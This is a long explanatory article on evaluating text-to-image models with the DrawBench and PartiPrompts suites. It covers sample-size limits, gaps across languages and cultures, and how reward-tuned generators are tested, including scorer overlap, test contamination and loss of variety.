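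If evaluators see no faults in 200 prompts, the fault rate f could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%, the rate that would give a clean result 5% of the time (by the same formula, (1 − f)²⁰⁰ = 0.05). A service that makes a million images a day could therefore pass a 200-prompt test without a single fault and still produce about 15,000 faulty images daily. For 1,600 prompts, the limit is about 0.2%, or 2,000 faulty images a day.

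If the tuned model has a fault on two prompts and the base model has it on none, chance could easily explain the difference, so this is not enough to blame the tuning. If the base model still has none, the difference becomes statistically significant only when the tuned model has the fault on six prompts, or 3% of DrawBench. Evaluators who see an alarming image should look for more like it instead of waiting for a significant result.

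Generating eight images with different seeds for each of 200 prompts gives 1,600 images, which is a good way to find rare faults that can occur at random in any image, such as a sixth finger. It is much less useful for finding faults that depend on the prompt.

All these calculations assume that the prompts are a random sample of what people ask for, but neither suite is one. In *EvalMuse-40K*, Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of test prompts in general, most of which come from templates or researchers' imagination. They took half of their own prompts, 2,000, from DiffusionDB, a collection of 1.8 million prompts written by real users.

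The 1.5% limit therefore does not strictly apply to DrawBench. The true fault rate among ordinary requests could be lower, because DrawBench's prompts are unusually hard, or higher, because people ask for many things that the list leaves out. If a fault appears only with a kind of request missing from the list, adding raters or seeds will not reveal it.

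## English wording and gaps in what the prompts describe

Both suites contain only English prompts. *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) reports that only about 20% of the world's population speaks English fluently. Many people who use image generators therefore probably write in another language.

If a developer translates "a family", one of the PartiPrompts, into Hindi and the images get lower ratings than those from the English version, the developer can't tell why from the scores alone. The model may not understand Hindi. It may understand the prompt but draw a different kind of family, which isn't necessarily a mistake. Or the images may be just as good, but the raters who read Hindi may be stricter than those who judged the English version.

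Researchers can separate these effects by changing one thing at a time. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a study of the values that generated images convey in different languages, used a language model to translate each scenario without adapting it to local customs, and named a country in a separate sentence. The researchers could then change the language without changing the country, or the reverse. An evaluator can also keep the raters the same by generating images from the Hindi prompts and showing raters the English originals, because raters only need to know what the user wanted.

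### Prompts that change when translated

Some prompts test the model's handling of English itself. DrawBench's "Tcennis rpacket" relies on misspellings that can't be reproduced in Chinese, which isn't written with letters. In PartiPrompts, "The horse raced past the barn fell" is confusing only because "raced" can be two forms of the verb, so a translation that uses the correct form removes the difficulty. Another prompt asks for the cover of a book called "Backpropaganda" by I.C. Gradients, a pun on backpropagation, which is a method for training neural networks. A translator would have to invent a new pun, which would change the words the model has to draw.

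Translation can also remove the ambiguity that a prompt tests. In the two PartiPrompts about a dog that chases a cat up a tree, the model has to work out which animal "it" refers to. In German, the pronoun shows which animal is meant, because the word for cat is feminine and the word for dog is masculine.

Prompts about jobs have a similar problem. The English phrase "a scientist" doesn't specify the person's sex, but a Spanish translator has to choose between "un científico" and "una científica". *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (2024) describes a study that needed several sets of translations for its occupation prompts because the wording was not inherently neutral.

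Quoted text is even harder to translate. If a translator leaves "KEEP OFF THE GRASS" in English, a Chinese user's prompt includes a foreign language. If the translator changes it, the model has to draw Chinese characters, which is a different task. *UltraText Bench* (2026), a test of writing in images, avoids the problem by not translating. Its 216 English and 216 Chinese prompts follow the same plan of categories and difficulty levels, but the researchers wrote each set separately to suit its cultural setting, so a model's English and Chinese results can't be compared prompt by prompt.

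*ERNIE-ViLG 2.0* (2022), a paper on a Chinese image generator, translated part of DrawBench within months of the suite's release. The researchers first removed the Text, Rare Words and Misspellings categories, which they considered unfair to compare across languages, and chose 150 of the remaining 162 prompts at random. They added 150 from the test set for an earlier version of their model, then translated the prompts by hand and proofread them, so all 300 exist in both Chinese and English. Removing those categories was sensible, but they are three of the four that probably favoured Imagen, so a score on the translated prompts isn't comparable with a score on the full DrawBench.

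*Large Multilingual Models Pivot Zero-Shot Multimodal Learning across Languages* (2023) describes a looser adaptation called Chinese Drawbench, with 174 prompts in eight categories, including Chinese culture, which has no counterpart in the original. One prompt asks for Li Bai, an eighth-century poet, piloting a spaceship, and another is a line of classical verse about the moon rising over the sea. This is probably a better test for Chinese users than a literal translation. But it can't be used to measure how much worse a model performs in Chinese than in English, because the prompts differ in content as well as language.

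PartiPrompts doesn't seem to have an established translation, probably in part because translating and proofreading about 1,600 prompts is a lot of work.

### How results differ by language

Two months after PartiPrompts appeared, *Text to Image Generation* (2022) reported that results from image generators varied across four languages, even for short sentences made of common words.

*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (HEIM), by Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), tested 26 models on a wide range of tasks. It used DrawBench and PartiPrompts only in English, and tested other languages with COCO captions translated into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. On a scale of 1 to 5, DALL-E 2 had the best human ratings for alignment in English, with 4.44. It scored 4.28 in Spanish, 3.90 in Chinese and 1.80 in Hindi.

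Most of the other models also did worse outside English, but CogView2 did better with Chinese prompts than with English ones. GigaGAN and the DeepFloyd-IF models seemed to handle Hindi, but DALL-E 2 could not. A ranking based on English prompts would therefore have been a poor guide for Hindi speakers.

The gaps persisted in newer models. *IMAGINE-E* (2025) reports that FLUX.1 did poorly with Chinese and Japanese prompts, and that Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3 did poorly with Japanese ones. DALL-E 3 and Ideogram 2.0 did well with Spanish and French prompts. The researchers suggest that the weaker models may have text encoders that support only English.

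In *NeoBabel*, Derakhshani, Varghese and colleagues (2025) measured the differences on DPG-Bench, a set of long descriptive prompts. Gemini, Google's language model, translated the prompts into five languages, and people checked and corrected the translations. The table shows automatic alignment scores (higher is better) for four of the models.

| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese | Persian | Hindi |
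|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus Pro | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| BLIP3-o 8B | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| NeoBabel | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Show-o | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Janus Pro was the best model in English but scored very low in Hindi and Persian. Several models beat NeoBabel, the team's own model, in English, but it beat all of them in every other language. Gemini had also translated some of NeoBabel's training captions, so the wording of the test may have suited it. That could explain part of NeoBabel's lead, but not why Janus Pro's score fell from 0.84 to 0.12. Janus Pro and BLIP3-o both rely on multilingual language models, so the ability to process Hindi text is evidently not enough for a model to draw what a Hindi prompt describes.

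Automatic scores in other languages can also be misleading because many scorers work only in English. For *X2I* (2025), researchers had to translate non-English prompts back into English to score the images. Scores were lower for non-English prompts, partly because of translation errors.

Many commercial services rewrite a user's prompt before the image generator receives it. According to *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), Imagen and DALL-E 3 returned every rewritten prompt in English, whatever language the user had written in. GPT-Image, which used a small language model for the rewriting, translated some prompts and left others in the original language.

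If a service translates every prompt into English, an English suite is a reasonable test of its image generator but misses any translation mistakes. *PEA-Diffusion* (2023) reports that translating first can lose important information even from ordinary prompts. The loss doesn't seem to be large in every language, though. The paper's own method, which avoids translation, did better than translating first in Chinese, Italian and Japanese but slightly worse in Russian and Korean.

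### Cultural knowledge in the prompts

Even a perfect translation of the prompts would cover only what a team at Google thought of in 2022. PartiPrompts includes the Great Wall, Ha Long Bay in Vietnam and a bowl of pho, but many of its foreign subjects are famous everywhere, while its everyday details are often American. Examples include the highway U.S. 101, a check for $10,000, a family posing at Mount Rushmore, and fireworks in red, white and blue. A model could do well on all of these prompts and still be unable to depict a bus stop in Lagos accurately.

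Raters also need to know what a prompt refers to. "The Alamo" is a Basic prompt, but someone who has never seen the building can't tell if the picture shows the right one. The Parti annotators, who were not native English speakers, may not all have known it.

The suites are also bad at revealing a model's cultural defaults. Yu and colleagues noticed in informal tests that prompts about wedding clothes tended to produce stereotypically female Western outfits. A side-by-side comparison would probably miss this, because a white dress fits a prompt that doesn't mention a country.

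The language of the prompt can change these defaults. Holtermann and colleagues wrote 1,539 simple English prompts, such as "A photo of a German person", covering 171 cultural identities. Native speakers translated them into 13 other languages, and seven models generated the images. The researchers then scored each image by comparing its embedding, e, with two averages:

score = cos(e, average for the culture named) − cos(e, average for the prompt's language)

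The first average covers all images meant to show that culture, whatever the language of the prompt. The second covers all images generated from prompts in that language, whatever culture they named. If a Finnish prompt is for a picture of a German person, a negative score means the picture looks more like the usual result of a Finnish prompt than like the usual picture of a German.

Six of the seven models had negative average scores. SDXL had the lowest, at −0.048, and AltDiffusion, a multilingual model, had the only positive one, at 0.05. These averages are small on a scale from −1 to 1. However, all but one of the models leaned strongly towards the language's usual image in at least two languages.

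A negative score for Finnish could mean that the model has a stereotype about Finland, or that it can't read Finnish and produces similar pictures for every Finnish prompt. The researchers found that prompts in languages with strongly negative scores often produced stereotyped images, so cultural associations seem to be part of the explanation. Neither DrawBench nor PartiPrompts can detect either problem, because both problems appear only when the prompt's language changes.

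To check the score, the team asked a German, an Indian and a Chinese annotator to choose which of five cultural identities best described each of 450 images. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of the disagreement involved identities the researchers had added at random as wrong answers. The score matched the majority's choice 74% of the time. Raters from different backgrounds can therefore agree fairly well on the main question, but a study that recruits all its raters in one country cannot show where raters from elsewhere would differ.

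### Short prompts and real requests

One of the longest PartiPrompts, a description of *The Starry Night*, is 92 tokens long (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a text encoder takes as input). Parti accepted at most 128 tokens and CLIP's text encoder accepts 77, so much longer prompts would have been of little use in 2022.

Most users may write simpler prompts than Parti's developers did, but they seldom seem to write ones as short as "a snail". *WeGenBench* (2026) has 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese general prompts, in 16 kinds of scenario based on real traffic. Only 11.7% of the English prompts have ten words or fewer, and 47.1% have between 21 and 40. The Chinese prompts average 94 characters, and the longest has 736. The researchers selected the prompts carefully, so these lengths are only indirect evidence of what people type.

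Other teams have also tried to match their prompts to what users want. *Seedream 2.0* (2025) describes a list of 240 prompts, each in Chinese and English, with a mix of subjects based on surveys of users' preferences. Meta tested its Emu model in 2023 on a list of user requests as well as PartiPrompts. Lee and colleagues added prompts for logos, web pages and magazine covers, which are common design jobs but don't have their own categories in DrawBench or PartiPrompts.

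Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used much longer prompts in *DETAILMASTER*. The 4,116 prompts average 285 tokens, about three times as many as the *Starry Night* description. The researchers started with detailed captions of photographs and used language models to add the appearance and position of each main object, the lighting, and the relationships between objects. Another model then checked how many of these details appeared in each generated image. The table gives the percentage of details that two of the strongest models got right.

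| Type of detail | FLUX.1-dev | GPT Image-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 95.8 | 97.5 |
| Lighting | 97.1 | 98.9 |
| Style | 94.8 | 97.7 |
| Relationships | 47.5 | 63.1 |
| Positions | 41.6 | 53.9 |
| Attributes of objects | 51.5 | 59.4 |
| Attributes of animals | 45.8 | 48.0 |
| Attributes of people | 34.9 | 40.4 |

Both models got the general look of the scene almost entirely right but missed about half of the specifics. This is a problem for a test that relies on quick human judgments, because an image with the right mood and setting can look like a good match until someone checks each detail.

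Accuracy also fell as prompts got longer in all ten models the team examined for this. The scores are percentages of details, not whole prompts, so the fall can't be explained by longer prompts having more details to get wrong. A suite of mostly short prompts would not reveal that a model gets a larger share of details wrong in long ones.

These prompts are also unlike typical requests, since few people would describe a picture so exhaustively, and the 2025 results don't show how well current models handle them. *UniGenBench++* (2025) offers a more direct way to study prompt length, with a short and a long version of each prompt in both English and Chinese. But a language model wrote the long versions, and the researchers warn that it could add new elements to the request. A difference in results between the two versions may therefore come from the added content as well as the length.

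### Animals in place of people

Many prompts in PartiPrompts describe animals doing what people normally do, such as a raccoon wearing formal clothes or dogs playing poker. Yu and colleagues deliberately used animals in place of people because they worried that models trained on images from the web would reproduce stereotypes about groups such as lawyers, flight attendants and homemakers, and that models could be used to make fake images of real people. They did not intend anyone to use Parti to generate images of people.

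Using animals in place of people was a responsible choice for a research model, but it makes PartiPrompts less useful for testing products used to make portraits and advertisements. People is only one of its 12 categories, and DrawBench has no such category. Animals also make anatomical errors harder to spot, since almost anyone will notice a hand with six fingers, but few raters know exactly how a raccoon's paw should hold a cane.

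Results from Jiao and colleagues suggest that people are harder to generate as well as easier to criticise. GPT Image-1 got 59% of the attributes right for objects, 48% for animals and 40% for people. When the checking model found the person in the image, 94% of the attributes were correct, slightly more than for objects. So most of the errors came from people who were missing from the image, or whom the checking model failed to find, rather than from details such as the wrong clothes or age.

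Bias has to be measured across many images, because a single picture of "a scientist" can be excellent even if the model draws the same sort of person every time. Lee and colleagues did this and found that DALL-E 2, which scored best on alignment in their tests, was one of the more biased models on gender. An evaluator who looked only at how well each image matched its prompt would have missed this.

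### When English alone is enough

There is a good case for using only English, since the Imagen and Parti teams wanted to rank models that had learned mostly from English captions. A single English list gives every model the same wording and lets the same raters judge all the images. A translated list would take much more work to prepare, and raters could mistake translation errors for model failures.

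The case for using only English prompts is even stronger when raters compare a base model with its reward-tuned version, since both usually have the same text encoder. Translating the prompts would add little if the developer only wants to know whether tuning helped with English requests like those on the list.

This defence fails when the models were trained on different mixes of languages. Janus Pro beat NeoBabel by 0.09 on the English version of DPG-Bench but lost by 0.51 on the Hindi version. The defence also fails when a developer claims that tuning improved a model for its users in general, because the tuning could have made images from Hindi prompts worse without changing any result on DrawBench or PartiPrompts.

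English speakers don't all write like the Google researchers who wrote PartiPrompts. Lee and colleagues rewrote COCO captions in African American dialect and, separately, changed the gender of the people in them. About half of the models got lower alignment ratings with the changed captions. With the dialect captions, the rating of Openjourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Midjourney images, fell by 0.25 points out of 5. Models fine-tuned this way were generally more sensitive to the changes. Their fine-tuning didn't use a reward, but the finding gives developers a reason to check whether reward fine-tuning has the same effect.

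## How reward-tuned models have been tested on the two suites

The Imagen and Parti teams compared separate models, or larger and smaller versions of one model. Researchers who tune a generator on preferences need to compare the tuned model with the version before tuning, and they have used both suites to do this. People judged the images in some studies, but a program judged them in many others.

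### Diffusion-DPO and the studies that followed

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early and influential way of tuning an image generator on human votes. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language models that needs no separate reward model. The training data are pairs of images for the same prompt, in which someone preferred image w to image l. Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *FestDPO*, give the quantity that DPO minimises for each pair:

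loss = −log σ(β · [log(tuned(w)/base(w)) − log(tuned(l)/base(l))])

Here tuned(w) and base(w) are the probabilities that the tuned and base models produce image w. The loss falls as tuning increases the probability of the preferred image relative to that of the rejected one. The formula follows from the Bradley–Terry model and the KL-penalised objective, so DPO has the same goal as reward fine-tuning but doesn't require training a separate reward model. The probability that a diffusion model will produce a given image is hard to calculate, so Diffusion-DPO uses an approximation.

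Later researchers often use Diffusion-DPO as a baseline, but they compare their methods with it in quite different ways. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports a study in which human annotators answered three questions about each pair of images. The researchers drew 100 prompts equally from PartiPrompts and two newer lists, so only about 33 came from PartiPrompts. With one verdict per prompt, 33 prompts give a margin of error of ±17 percentage points.

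*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) also reports human votes comparing its method with versions of Diffusion-DPO, but all 60 prompts came from HPDv2, a dataset of human preferences. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses PartiPrompts and calculates win rates over Diffusion-DPO with automatic scorers.

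### Flow-GRPO: DrawBench as a check on image quality

Liu and colleagues gave DrawBench a new job when they developed Flow-GRPO, a method of reward fine-tuning. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for three separate tasks, with and without the KL penalty that keeps a model close to its base:

- For composition, the reward came from an object detector that checked counts, colours and positions. A picture with three giraffes instead of four, for example, earned 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.
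- For writing, the reward was the share of the requested text that the model got right, based on how many letters would need changing.
- For human preference, the reward was PickScore, which its developers trained on votes from Pick-a-Pic, an open collection of users' prompts and choices.

A model could score higher on these rewards while its images got worse in other ways. To check for this, the team generated images from DrawBench prompts and scored them with five automatic metrics. Higher scores are better in every column.

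| Task and penalty | Result on the task | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| Composition, no penalty | 63% → 95% | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| Composition, with penalty | 63% → 95% | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Writing, no penalty | 59% → 93% | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
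| Writing, with penalty | 59% → 92% | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| Preference, no penalty | 21.72 → 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| Preference, with penalty | 21.72 → 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

For composition and writing, the check revealed a loss of image quality that the training reward did not show. The two composition models were equally accurate on their task, but the one trained without the penalty scored 2.77 on DeQA, a measure of image quality, while the one trained with it scored 4.07.

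The check missed a problem with the model tuned on PickScore without a penalty. All five scores were higher than the base model's, but the model produced images in a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. The scorers rate one image at a time, so they can't detect this lack of variety. Liu and colleagues also suspect that the quality scores did not fall because PickScore overlaps with the scorers they used for evaluation.

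### Human votes on tuned models in 2026

The most useful human results come from Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*. They also tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using many different rewards. Their own reward, Swap-Pair, uses a vision-language model to compare images two at a time, in both orders, and scores each image by how many others it beats.

The team held out 992 prompts from PartiPrompts and DrawBench during development. Five raters then compared images for 300 of these prompts, which gave 1,500 judgments for each pair of models. A tie counted as half a win.

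| Swap-Pair model against | Preferred overall (95% interval) | Better match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.0% (58.2–65.8) | 58.3% |
| Model tuned on PickScore | 56.5% (53.0–60.0) | 58.8% |
| Model tuned on HPSv2.1 | 58.1% (54.6–61.6) | 59.7% |

This is good evidence that reward fine-tuning can produce images people prefer, on prompts that nobody used to develop the method. The sample was large enough to detect an advantage of this size, and the interval accounts for differences between prompts and between raters.

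In *ExploreNet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller study with 72 prompts, 12 from each of six lists, including DrawBench and PartiPrompts. Three annotators chose among images from the base model, a version tuned with Flow-GRPO, and a version tuned with ExploreNet, which learns where to add random variation during training. They had to consider the match to the full prompt first and visual quality second.

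Both tuned models, Flow-GRPO and ExploreNet, were trained on GenEval 2's automatic score. Flow-GRPO raised that score from 0.24 to 0.50 but did much less well in human evaluation. It won 118 of 216 judgments against the base model and tied eight, or 56.5% with ties split. The 95% interval runs from 48.6% to 64.4%, so people may have had no preference. A large loss is unlikely, though a decline in looks could be hard to see because annotators put the prompt first. ExploreNet did better, with 67.2% across its comparisons with the other two models.

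Only 24 of the 72 prompts came from DrawBench and PartiPrompts, too few to draw a separate conclusion from. Lee and colleagues' FestDPO study has the same limitation, with 20 PartiPrompts prompts out of 80. Its 15 raters were collaborators, lab members and friends of the team, who scored unlabelled images from 1 to 5. On the PartiPrompts prompts, tuning raised the average alignment score from 3.50 to 4.14 and the average aesthetics score from 3.08 to 3.79.

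Lee and colleagues had trained the model on Pick-a-Pic votes, but its gain does not seem limited to the kind of prompt found there. Alignment improved by 0.64 points on PartiPrompts and 0.57 on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts.

In all three studies, raters saw one image per model for each prompt, instead of the best of 16 as in the Parti study. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) shows how much such selection can help a base model. A model tuned to render text in images got the words right in 57.5% of its images, compared with 32.8% for the base model. With a perfect picker, the base model needed 3.3 attempts per prompt to match the tuned model. With a text-reading program as the picker, it needed 5.6, and with a general vision-language model, it had not caught up after 32. An automatic judge produced these results, and no human checked them. They suggest that Parti's procedure could hide a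 tuned model's entire advantage if the picker is good enough.

Other teams have had people evaluate tuned models, but on different prompts. For example, *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a human comparison of five models, including one tuned with Flow-GRPO, on 100 prompts from HPDv2. Such studies can show whether tuning worked, but not whether the results would be the same on DrawBench or PartiPrompts.

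### From human raters to automatic scorers

DrawBench was kept short so that human evaluation would be practical. Automatic scorers remove that constraint, and researchers can rerun them after every change to their method. Many researchers now use automatic scorers with both suites. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), for instance, reports win rates on PartiPrompts from six scorers, along with their average.

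The term "win rate" can mislead because its meaning differs between studies. The Parti team based it on annotators' majority votes. In these newer studies, it is the share of prompts on which a program gave the tuned model's image a higher score, however small the difference. The program also has no "indifferent" option.

The prompts also serve a different purpose when scoring is automatic. The Imagen team wrote "Five cars on the street" so that a person could count the cars, but several popular scorers are built on CLIP, which is poor at counting. The aesthetic score is computed without the prompt, so DrawBench serves only to produce 200 varied images, and a beautiful image of four cars can score higher than a plain image of five.

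Scorers can also disagree so much that their average means little. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) compares several tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the base model on PartiPrompts. One version, tuned with a method called SPIN, beat the base model on 82% of prompts by aesthetic score and 73% by PickScore, but only 39% by CLIP score. These results suggest that the pictures became more attractive but matched their prompts less well, a difference hidden by the version's 66% average over five scorers.

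Vision-language models can follow more detailed instructions than these scorers, but their choices can depend on how the images are presented. When Chang and colleagues showed their judge each pair of images in only one order, it chose the first image 62.5% of the time. When they put several images in one message, adding an image that the judge rated as worse could change which of the best two it chose. A study that replaces human raters with such a judge should at least show it each pair in both orders.

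### When the scorer resembles the training reward

A scorer is weakest as a test when it resembles the reward that the model trained on. Any reward is partly a measure of what people want and partly error, such as too much credit for sharp detail. Tuning can raise both parts. In a simplified model, with every quantity on the same scale, a second scorer will report

measured gain = real gain + ρ · (gain from the reward's errors)

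where ρ describes how closely the second scorer's errors follow those of the reward. Suppose tuning raises the reward by 10 points, of which 3 are a real improvement and 7 are error. The reward itself has ρ = 1 and reports the full 10 points. A scorer with ρ = 0.8 reports 8.6, which seems to confirm the result. One with ρ = 0 reports 3.

Two scorers can make the same errors because they learned from the same votes, are built on the same network, or learned from voters with similar tastes. The table shows what some common scorers share with PickScore, based partly on Zhou and colleagues' descriptions.

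| Scorer | What it learned from | What it shares with PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Votes between images in another dataset | CLIP, and the aim of predicting preferences |
| ImageReward | Experts' comparisons of images | The aim of predicting preferences |
| Aesthetic score | People's ratings of images | CLIP |
| CLIP score | Images and their captions, with no votes | CLIP |
| GenEval's object detector | Labelled photographs | Neither |

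Chang and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. The next table gives each tuned model's win rate over the base model on the 992 held-out prompts, according to three scorers. Raters compared only the Swap-Pair model directly with the base model. The other two figures in the last column are Bradley–Terry estimates based on the human results above, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

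| Reward used in training | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 79.3% | 65.9% | 59.6% | about 56% |
| HPSv2.1 | 63.1% | 80.2% | 59.1% | about 54% |
| Swap-Pair | 57.8% | 62.4% | 61.9% | 62.0% |

Each scorer gave a win rate of about 80% to the model trained on it, but people probably preferred that model only slightly to the base. Using a similar scorer instead did not solve the problem. HPSv2.1 ranked the PickScore model above the Swap-Pair model, and PickScore did the same for the HPSv2.1 model, but people preferred the Swap-Pair model to both. Of the three scorers, only ImageReward ranked the same model first as people did.

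The same estimate for prompt matching is about 49% for both the PickScore and HPSv2.1 models, so tuning on these scorers doesn't seem to have made images match their prompts any better. VQAScore, which also measures how well images match prompts, gave similar results on a separate list of prompts, with 49.2% for the PickScore model and 48.6% for the HPSv2.1 model.

*NoiseAR* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the generator unchanged and learns to choose better starting noise. The team generated 20 images for each of 2,000 prompts and scored them with a combination of ImageReward, PickScore and a third preference scorer called MPS. They paired the best and worst images for each prompt when the scores were far enough apart, which left 348 pairs for DPO training. They then tested the method on DrawBench with three generators and six scorers, including the three used to select the training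 pairs.

Scores from all three scorers used to pick the training pairs rose for every generator. HPSv2, which wasn't used to pick them, rose for two generators and fell for one, and CLIP score didn't rise for any. Most of the changes were tiny, so chance may explain some of the pattern. But the results give little support to the team's view that DPO made images more consistent with their prompts, since CLIP score is the only one of the six scorers that measures consistency alone.

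In the FestDPO study, PickScore favoured the tuned model over its base on 68% of PartiPrompts prompts. PickScore and the tuned model were both developed using Pick-a-Pic votes, but human raters also preferred the tuned model, by a wide margin. Related scorers can therefore be useful, though human ratings were needed to confirm that PickScore had favoured the right model.

The best choice is a scorer that measures something people care about in a different way from the reward, such as an object detector for a model tuned on preference votes. Being unrelated to the reward isn't enough, because a program that measures file size would share few errors with PickScore but wouldn't help judge image quality.

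### Are the prompts still held out?

Prompts are held out if they played no part in training a model or in choosing between versions of it. DrawBench and PartiPrompts have been public since 2022, so researchers can no longer assume that the prompts in either suite are held out. Hugging Face hosts copies of both lists, and some copies include generated images that could easily end up in later training data.

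If the base model saw the prompts in training, its tuned version has the same advantage, so comparing the two should still be reasonably fair. Overlap with the tuning data is more serious because it helps only the tuned model. Overlap with the reward model's training data also matters. Pick-a-Pic's users typed their own prompts, and some may have copied them from a published list. The reward model could then be unusually accurate on those prompts, and tuning would look more successful on them than on others. This risk has not been confirmed for any of the models above.

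Training prompts that merely resemble a suite's prompts can also compromise the test. For the writing task, Liu and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO on 20,000 prompts of the form "A sign that says", followed by a phrase in quotation marks. Seven DrawBench prompts have the same form, including the one for "NeurIPS". The composition task used templates about the number, colour and position of everyday objects, much like the 64 prompts in DrawBench's Counting, Colors and Positional categories.

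The team removed GenEval's test prompts from the composition training set, including versions that differed only in the order of the objects. After composition training with the penalty, ImageReward on DrawBench rose from 0.87 to 1.03, but part of that rise may still come from DrawBench prompts that resemble the training task. A separate score for the categories that don't resemble it would show how well the model handles unfamiliar requests.

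Researchers can also spoil a test without training on its prompts, by using it to decide which version of a model to report. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages of training, and may pick the one with the best score. The choice of when to stop matters a good deal because, according to *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025), images from Diffusion-DPO drift towards oversaturation or distortion as training goes on.

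Suppose ten checkpoints are all as good as the base model, and each is compared with it once on every DrawBench prompt. Each win rate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and the highest of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The highest-scoring checkpoint will therefore win about 55% of prompts on average, despite being no better than the base model. On PartiPrompts, which has 1,600 prompts, it will win about 52%. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so the inflation is usually smaller, but also trying different settings would increase it.

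The NoiseAR team seems to have chosen a setting using the test prompts. They compared five sizes for the patches in which the program generates noise and chose the size with the best scores, and those scores match NoiseAR's reported DrawBench results with SDXL. The bias is probably small, because the chosen size scored 76.0 on ImageReward and the next best scored 75.0, while NoiseAR's lead over ordinary noise was more than 20 points.

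Zhou and colleagues' work on faster generators, which does not involve a reward, raises a similar question. They chose a key setting separately for each base model from a small set of candidates. Their paper compares values of that setting on DrawBench and PartiPrompts, the same suites it uses for its main results. If those comparisons guided the choice, the final scores are somewhat too high.

Other teams avoided letting test results influence their choices. Li and colleagues saved an ExploreNet checkpoint every 60 updates but did not use scores to select the one they reported, from step 3,000. They also chose the 72 prompts for their human study before generating any images. Chang and colleagues developed their method on other prompts and used the 992 prompts from the two suites only for testing.

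Ban and colleagues chose their checkpoint using 1,000 prompts from Arena, then tested it on 791 public prompts from another source, which they had not used to train the model, adjust the reward or choose the checkpoint. An AI judge preferred the final model to its base on 60.1% of the 791 prompts, compared with 52.7% for a version tuned only on the preference reward. The gain was smaller than on the Arena prompts, which the team attributes to the new prompts being simpler. Some of the difference could also arise because the team chose the checkpoint for its results on Arena prompts.

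## Failures of reward fine-tuning that the suites can miss, and how to expose them

The Imagen and Parti teams filled their prompt suites with requests that the base models of 2022 often got wrong. But reward fine-tuning can damage what the base model already did well. Performance has more room to fall on a prompt the base model nearly always gets right, such as a cow, than on one it almost always gets wrong, such as ten red apples.

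Hong and colleagues tuned two sizes of the image generator Janus-Pro on HPSv2, and GPT-4o scored the images before and after.

| Model | Realism | Aesthetics | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | 0.36 → 0.45 | 0.38 → 0.61 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.55 → 0.65 | 0.43 → 0.42 |

The small model improved on every measure. The large model started with more realistic images and lost some of that realism, even as its aesthetic score rose. This suggests that training that helps a weak model can harm a strong one, though two models are too few to establish a rule.

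This gives the prompts that models have outgrown a second use, because they can still reveal that tuning has broken something.

### Less variety between seeds

Reward models usually score one image at a time, so nothing in the reward encourages a generator to keep producing different pictures for the same prompt. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, worked out what follows. Suppose a model's images for a prompt fall into several kinds, such as front views and side views, and kind k makes up a share w(k) of them. If training only raises the average reward, the shares change like this:

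rate of change of w(k) = w(k) · (average reward of kind k − average reward of all images)

During reward fine-tuning, kinds of images that score above average become more common and the others become rarer, until only the highest-scoring kind is left. This can happen even when its score is only slightly higher and people like the other kinds just as much.

A KL penalty should stop this process before it is complete. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give the balance between two images, A and B, in an ideally trained model:

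tuned(A)/tuned(B) = base(A)/base(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose the base model is equally likely to produce A and B, and A's reward is 0.1 higher. With β = 0.1, the tuned model produces A about 2.7 times as often as B. With β = 0.02, it produces A about 148 times as often. The penalty therefore preserves variety only if it is strong compared with the differences in reward. DiverseGRPO also found that the first third of the denoising steps accounts for about 66% of the variety between images, and that the usual penalty is weakest in those steps.

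To measure variety, an evaluator generates K images of one prompt with different seeds and takes the mean distance between every pair:

variety = [2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

The distance d is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two images' embeddings. Four images make six pairs. If three are identical and the fourth is 0.4 away from each, three pairs have a distance of 0.4 and three have 0, so the variety is 0.2. With one image there are no pairs, so the measure is undefined.

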